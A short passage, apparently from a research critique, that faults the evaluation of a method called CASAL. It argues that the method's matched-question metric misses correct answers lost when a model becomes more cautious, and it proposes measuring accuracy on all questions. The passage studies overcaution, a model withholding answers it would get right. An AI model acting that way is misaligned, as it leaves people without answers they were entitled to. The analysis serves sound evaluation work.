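CASAL's matched questions have a gap too, because they leave out questions the model gets right four to six times out of ten. A model that becomes more cautious is especially likely to lose correct answers on these. Some correct answers also go uncounted in the unknown group, where the model may have been right up to three times out of ten. Measuring base accuracy on all the questions before and after training would include both losses.
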